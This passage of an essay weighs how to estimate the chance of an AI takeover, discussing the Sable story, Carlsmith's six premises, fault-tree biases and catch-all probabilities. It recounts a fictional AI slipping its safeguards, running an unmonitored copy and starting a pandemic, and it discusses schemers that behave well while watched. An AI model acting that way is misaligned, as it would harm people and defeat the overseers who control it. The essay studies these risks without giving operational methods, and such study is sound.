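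In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford collected evidence of a similar failure among scientists, using nineteenth-century theories of heredity as his case studies. According to a review by Votsis, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. When someone reasons by elimination, rejecting every rival on a list supports the remaining theory only if the list was complete. Similarly, a critic who has refuted every takeover plan he knows of may have missed others.

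In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) argue that the strength of Stanford's argument depends on whether scientists who missed a theory could have conceived of it at the time. When preparing for an AI, consulting more people with more varied backgrounds might reveal a plan that others have merely overlooked. It would not reveal a plan that nobody could yet conceive of, just as no amount of brainstorming in the tenth century would have produced the air conditioner.

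Stanford's cases are limited evidence about takeover. They concern fundamental theories, and engineers can often succeed using a theory that later turns out to be wrong. The cases also cannot show that anything is incomprehensible to humans, because human scientists eventually thought of every later theory in the record.

### Deutsch on what people can explain

The physicist David Deutsch claims that nothing explicable is beyond human understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if the problem is only speed and memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also rejected the idea that aliens could have special hardware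 for concepts we can't grasp, arguing that any such hardware could only be another computer.

If Deutsch is right, people could in principle understand any plan a superintelligence had. But he infers rather quickly that people who can carry out a computation can also understand it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the same essay wrote that he could have learned in kindergarten to perform every basic operation of a computer, but would have had no idea why he was doing any of it. The 262-move checkmate raises the same doubt, because people can use a computer to check that every move is correct and still not understand why the sequence works.

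Even if the claim is true, understanding a plan could take years. If an AI needed a billion words to explain a plan fully, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 23 years to finish. A team could divide the work, but then no member would have read the whole explanation. A computer could store it all, but people would still have to rely on summaries to judge how the parts fit together, and the summaries could leave out a crucial step.

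Being able to understand a solution also doesn't mean being able to find it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Someone given only 8,051, who looked for its factors by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each successive prime, would need 23 divisions to reach 83. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can still do the multiplication easily, but nobody knows a method that would let it find the factors in a reasonable time. Even if Deutsch is right that people would understand any plan a superintelligence explained to them, they might never think of it themselves.

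Checking whether a plan would work can also be hard. A tenth-century person could have tested an air conditioner by switching it on, but nobody can safely test a takeover plan by carrying it out. An AI planning a takeover would also have no reason to show people the plan, so those trying to stop it would have to find the plan before they could check it.

Deutsch's claim is more useful when an AI has to explain a proposal before people approve it, because they can take as long as they need to understand it and refuse it until they do. They would still have to make sure that the explanation was true and complete, since an AI could clearly explain a plan other than the one it would carry out.

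## Estimating the chance of a takeover from an incomplete list of plans

People deciding how much effort to put into preventing a takeover want to know how likely one is. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a takeover by each plan she has thought of, but a superintelligence might use one that isn't on her list. She has to decide how much she can infer about the missing plans from the ones she has listed.

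### What the story of Sable is for

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spends three chapters on a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable gets around its safeguards, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, and starts a pandemic. It later improves itself into a true superintelligence, and humanity does not survive.

In *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction". Any one path is very unlikely, but they think many paths lead to the same outcome.

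*Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains why the book tells a takeover story set in the near future. Some readers find a danger more real when they can picture it, and a near-future story is easier to write. The true future would probably be too strange to make a good story. Someone who went back to 1925 to explain social media and obesity would first have to change the listener's whole view of the world. The page therefore calls the book's story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". It also sketches other beginnings, such as a breakthrough after years of stalled progress, or a gradual spread of AI through the economy until coordinated AIs could push people aside.

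The Sable story makes most sense as a lower-bound scenario. It uses only means that humans understand and is offered as the least a superintelligence could do. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), Yudkowsky and Soares say they aimed for an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have skipped most of the plot by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

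A story like this sets a lower bound on what an AI could do, provided every step in it is possible. If Sable could take over by this route, so could a more capable AI in the same position. But the story is little help in estimating how likely a takeover is. A takeover by any route is at least as likely as one by Sable's route, which may have only a tiny chance of happening.

Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that Sable would get past so many obstacles. Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world that has had time to get used to such powerful systems.

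Yudkowsky and Soares could answer some of these objections by changing the details. They say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one. But if all ten assumed that nobody would notice what the AI was doing, a reader who doubted that assumption would have reason to doubt all of them.

### How much detail to ask for

Critics often ask for a more detailed story. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad. Nielsen sympathised but thought people should be glad of the vagueness, because the most direct proof of the danger would be working instructions for a catastrophe, and publishing them would make the catastrophe more likely.

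The lack of a complete public plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and it doesn't suggest that a secret one does, because someone with no plan would publish the same vague story as someone keeping one secret.

Nielsen also points out that any path to extinction that people can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. People can think up such a plan, but carrying it out can still take superhuman intelligence, as the persuasion experiments showed. Nielsen's point still explains why a critic can't reasonably demand to see a plan that only a superintelligence could have thought of.

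Nielsen's remaining difficulty is that a strong enough argument would change the outcome. If someone around 1940 had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. For this reason, he dislikes the phrase "probability of doom", which he has heard people at AI companies use as if their own choices made no difference. Separate estimates for different decisions avoid this fatalism.

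A scenario needs enough detail for a critic to find its weak points. It should include what the AI needs at each stage and which safeguard has to fail, but it doesn't have to include how to defeat the safeguard.

### Steps, routes and second attempts

Suppose a forecaster divides a takeover story into eight steps and gives each a 50 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all eight succeed is (½)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.4 per cent. This is correct for an AI that has one way to do each step and one attempt at it.

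If the AI has three independent ways to do each of the eight steps, and each way has a 50 per cent chance of working, it fails at a step only when all three fail. The chance of that is 12.5 per cent, so it has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting through each step. Its chance of getting through all eight is 0.875<sup>8</sup>, or about 34 per cent, which is almost 90 times what it would be with only one way to do each step.

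The AI might also have several complete routes to a takeover. If it has ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. But the routes might all depend on the same thing, such as whether people can switch off the AI's hardware in time. If either all the routes work or none do, the chance of a takeover is only 10 per cent.

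Most real cases would lie between these extremes. One way to model them is to treat the world as either secure, so that no route works, or vulnerable, so that each route has some independent chance of working. In every row of this table, each route has a 10 per cent chance of working overall.

| Chance that the world is vulnerable | Chance of each route if it is | Chance that at least one of ten routes works |
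|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

Two forecasters can therefore agree about every listed route and still give total chances of a takeover that differ more than sixfold. Copies of one AI add less than the same number of different AIs would, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes, as the agents at OpenAI did when they misjudged their test's scorer.

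Dependence between the steps within a single route has the opposite effect, because an AI that has managed seven difficult steps is probably good enough to manage an eighth. If one fact, such as the AI's ability, decided the result of all eight steps, the chance of completing them would be 50 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent.

The eight-step calculation also leaves out second attempts. Suppose the AI can keep trying a step until it succeeds, but each failure carries a probability *q* that people notice and stop it for good. With a 50 per cent chance on each attempt, its chance of eventually getting through one step is 1/(1 + *q*), and its chance of getting through all eight is

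(1/(1 + *q*))<sup>8</sup>.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends everything (*q*) | Chance of completing all eight steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 47% |

These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the difficulty of each step can disagree so much about the result. Yudkowsky and Soares picture an AI with many routes to takeover that can try another when one fails. Kraus pictures defences that could block several of those routes, and people who respond when they notice a problem. Much of the dispute is about how independent the routes are and whether the AI could recover from a failure. A story can't settle either question, because its writers decide which attempts fail and who notices.

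### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied a chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he meant, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks.

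His systems had to make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They did not have to be superintelligent. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
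| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

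The fifth row is the closest to a takeover. A reader who assumes that people will be able to build such systems can leave out the 65 per cent, which raises the result to about 8 per cent.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own best estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

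Multiplying probabilities is safer for general conditions, such as his premises, than for the steps of a particular plan. The fifth premise covers every way in which AI systems that had caused a trillion dollars of damage might go on to take control, so he did not have to guess which way they would choose. An AI also can't get around the first premise by changing its plans, because if nobody can build such systems, it won't exist.

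But Carlsmith conceded that not all of his conditions are necessary. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Given his probabilities, 5 per cent is therefore a lower bound, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises.

Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version, and Nate Soares put his own numbers into it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In each row of the table below, the last column uses Soares's figure for that row's premise and Carlsmith's figures for the other two.

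| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look worth using | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Unsafe ones, once in use, disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | |

Comparing 5 with 77 per cent shows only that the two men disagree. The last column shows that they disagree most about whether people could stop unsafe systems after deploying them. They disagree least about when people will be able to build the systems, although Soares said that most of his hope of survival came from having more time than he expected.

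### Long chains and vivid stories

Soares thought that even 77 per cent was probably too low, partly because he had estimated it in stages. Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. When people estimate the later premises in a chain, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, so their estimates are too low. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent will give a chain of ten near-certain steps at most a 35 per cent chance, and a chain of twenty at most 12 per cent. The conclusion may also be true even if one of the premises is false.

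Carlsmith knew of these biases. He tried the argument with fewer premises, then tried estimating the chance that things would go well, and got a risk of about 5 per cent each time. He didn't think these checks protected him much against the biases, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can hide conditions that must all hold.

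Vivid stories can push estimates the other way. In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

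Sable's plague could affect readers in the same way. It is one more thing that has to happen, but it also helps them picture how people might lose control.

There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. An estimate is more likely to be too low if the forecaster has just multiplied ten premises, and too high if she has just finished a frightening story. She can check for bias by estimating the chance of a takeover directly, then with three premises, then with eight. If she gets 30, 10 and 1 per cent, her estimate depends mostly on how she asked the question.

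Carlsmith had two further doubts that rearranging the premises would not remove. Visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

### The car that would not start

A list of takeover plans can also mislead people about what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this problem with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that fails to start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems".

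Participants divided the failures among the branches. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three branches missing. Those with the shorter tree should have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", making its share much larger.

| Participants | Branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | What it should have risen to | What people gave it |
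|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Experienced mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students should have made the last branch six times as large when the starting system and the ignition were left out, but they did not double it. Even the mechanics, who knew that cars have ignition systems, gave the last branch less than half of what they should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when it was split into two branches.

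Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that availability was the main one. People judged how likely a cause was by how easily it came to mind, and the missing causes did not come to mind. Confusion about which branch each cause belonged in made the problem worse.

A forecaster who has listed six takeover plans should therefore suspect that she has assigned too low a probability to plans she hasn't listed. The problem is probably worse for her than for the mechanics, who could have named the missing branches if prompted. She may be unable to think of the missing plans even with a prompt, just as the scientists could not conceive of later theories.

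The participants in the experiment already knew that the car had failed, and they only had to divide up the causes, not estimate how often cars fail. So the result suggests that people underestimate the chance that a takeover, if it happens, would come by an unlisted route, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the chance of a takeover. People would probably also allow too little for the missing branches in a tree of the ways a takeover attempt might fail.

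### The catch-all

The catch-all is the share of probability that a forecaster keeps for possibilities nobody has listed. Carlsmith gave it a lot of weight in his exchange with Soares. When he left out a few especially frightening technologies, he found takeover stories harder to tell, but he thought that "things we can't think of right now" might well be the biggest danger. Soares, who was far more pessimistic, had a catch-all for ways to survive, and said that most of his hope came from some surprise he hadn't thought of yet.

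A forecaster can work out how much the catch-all for unlisted routes adds. Let *L* be the chance of a takeover by a route on her list, and let *u* be the share of all possible takeovers that would come by some other route. The total chance is then

*L* / (1 − *u*).

Suppose the chance of a takeover by a listed route, *L*, is 5 per cent. If the share of takeovers that would come by unlisted routes, *u*, is 50 per cent, the total chance of a takeover is 10 per cent. The total rises to 25 per cent if *u* is 80 per cent, and to 50 per cent if *u* is 90 per cent.

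The value of *u* is hard to estimate. Companies sometimes hire people to try to break into their systems, and a forecaster could count how many got in by a route the defenders had not listed. But that count would probably give too low a figure for a superintelligence, and nobody knows by how much. As *u* gets close to 100 per cent, the listed routes provide almost no information about the total. The listed routes might also fail for reasons nobody has thought of, which would make *L* smaller.

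Some decision theorists go further and argue that someone in this position should not give a precise probability at all. A gambler rolling a die can list all six outcomes, but a forecaster who is *unaware* of some possibilities can't complete her list. She can add "something else" and assign it a probability, but she will have trouble revising that probability because she has to judge how likely new evidence would be under each possibility. She can do this for a plan she understands, but it is very hard to say how likely a month with no sign of trouble would be if an AI were following a plan she can't conceive of.

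People who take this view usually recommend a range of probabilities. Carlsmith gives a range of 1 to 40 per cent, but he got it by varying his answers to six questions, not by considering what the questions left out. A range that allowed for unlisted possibilities might be wider, and its ends would be as hard to justify as a single number.

Carlsmith defended giving numbers anyway, because people who try to influence the future are in effect betting on what will happen, even if they never write down the odds. Sometimes a range of probabilities is enough to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a takeover and would cost half a per cent of what people would lose in one. It is worth paying for whether the chance of a takeover is 1 or 40 per cent. If it cost 10 per cent of the loss, it would be worth paying for at 40 per cent but not at 1 per cent, and the forecaster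 should admit that her range doesn't settle the matter.

### "It would think of something"

A critic might suggest guarding the laboratories, and the forecaster might answer that the AI would do something else. He might then suggest cutting its internet connection, and she might answer that it would find a way round that too. If she would give the same answer to any defence he proposed, he is right to complain that nothing could count against her forecast.

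Some arguments do have this fault. The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose what happens, even against active opposition. It follows that people who build something more intelligent than themselves give up control over what happens. But under this definition, nobody can know that an AI is more intelligent than humanity until it has won. An AI that beat people at every test of reasoning but lost a struggle for power would not count as more intelligent than them.

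The same essay also makes a testable claim. It supposes that in the video game Dota 2, every 1,500 rating points triples a player's odds of winning. The best players are about 12,000 points above the average, so their odds against average opponents would be 6,561 to 1. The essay concludes that an AI would only have to be slightly and consistently better than people to take away their power. But by its own figures, a player who is 1,500 points ahead wins three games out of four, and odds of 6,561 to 1 require a lead of 12,000 points.

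The claim that an AI "would think of something" can be tested if the forecaster specifies the domain, the AI's resources, the defences and how often she expects the AI to succeed. The claim held up when new attackers beat the repaired versions of KataGo, but not when Stockfish, playing without its queen, failed to beat an amateur. Neither experiment was a takeover, but both tested the claim, because either could have had a different result.

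The claim that people would think of something is just as hard to refute. Nielsen grew up expecting nuclear war and disastrous overpopulation, and came to believe that pessimists often assume a problem has no solution because they don't know of one. For decades he hoped that unexpected progress would make the danger from AI obsolete too, but he now thinks the problem is rapidly getting worse. His change of mind is reasonable because he compared his hopes with what happened.

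*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invites unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such stories usually make the AI either too weak or too easy to align with human wishes. Writing one is a good way for readers to discover their own assumptions. But we can learn as little about humanity's chances from a flaw in one hopeful story as from a flaw in Sable's story.

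### What should change the estimate

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, or less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain AI is planning a takeover, and the AI then behaves well for a year. A harmless AI would certainly do this, and a patient schemer would do it 95 per cent of the time, so her estimate should fall only to 9.5 per cent. If instead the AI passes a test that a harmless AI would always pass and a schemer would pass only one time in five, her estimate should fall to about 2 per cent.

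Refuting one more plan or hearing one more frightening story should usually change the estimate very little, but defences that work against many plans should change it more. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that governments could make DNA laboratories check that they are not producing anything known to be dangerous, and that a great effort could make the internet much more secure. Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously check other AI systems' output for signs of malice. A forecaster should give such measures more weight once people have implemented and tested them.

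| Question | Would lower the estimate | Would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI want? | Developers can check what goals training has produced, and their methods keep working on more capable systems | Systems hide their aims or resist correction, even after training meant to prevent it |
| Can it find other routes? | In tests that allow any method, AI attackers stop succeeding once defenders have closed the known routes | Stronger attackers find a new route after every repair |
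| Would people notice a failed attempt? | Monitors catch most of the attempts that testers stage, including subtle ones | People discover real attempts late or by accident |
| Do the routes depend on the same thing? | People can cut off the AI's hardware, and they practise doing it | Hospitals, banks and power grids can no longer run without the AI |
| Do the defences depend on the same thing? | When one safeguard fails, the others still work | One flaw disables several safeguards at once |
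| How do people respond to trouble? | A serious incident leads to changes that last | Companies soon return to what they were doing before |

Some observations affect more than one row. A serious incident shows that an AI was willing and able to cause harm, which should raise the estimate, but it may also scare people into taking precautions. Carlsmith expected several such warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, so the probability he gave his fourth premise partly reflects how likely people are to ignore them. A forecaster who decides beforehand how she would interpret an incident will find it harder to treat whatever happens as confirmation.

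### A checklist for someone else's forecast

- What exactly does the forecaster predict, and by when? A trillion dollars of damage and a permanent loss of control are very different events.
- Does the number assume that a superintelligence exists, or does it include the chance that nobody builds one?
- What does the forecaster assume that developers and governments will do in the meantime?
- If there is a story, does the forecaster offer it as a prediction or as a lower bound? A prediction needs evidence for this route in particular. For a lower bound, check that every step is possible.
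- If the forecaster multiplies steps, does each probability take the earlier steps as given? Would a takeover really be impossible without each of them?
- What happens after a failed step? Look for the chance that people notice, and for the AI's chance to try again.
- If the forecaster combines several routes, could one safeguard block them all?
- How much of the estimate is for routes nobody has listed? Has the forecaster also allowed for unlisted ways in which an attempt might fail?
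- Does the answer stay roughly the same with fewer steps, or when the question is about the chance of avoiding a takeover?
- Has the forecaster discussed the estimate with anyone who disagrees?
- What could happen in the next year that would lower the number, what could raise it, and by how much?
- How wide is the range, and would you make the same decision at both ends of it?
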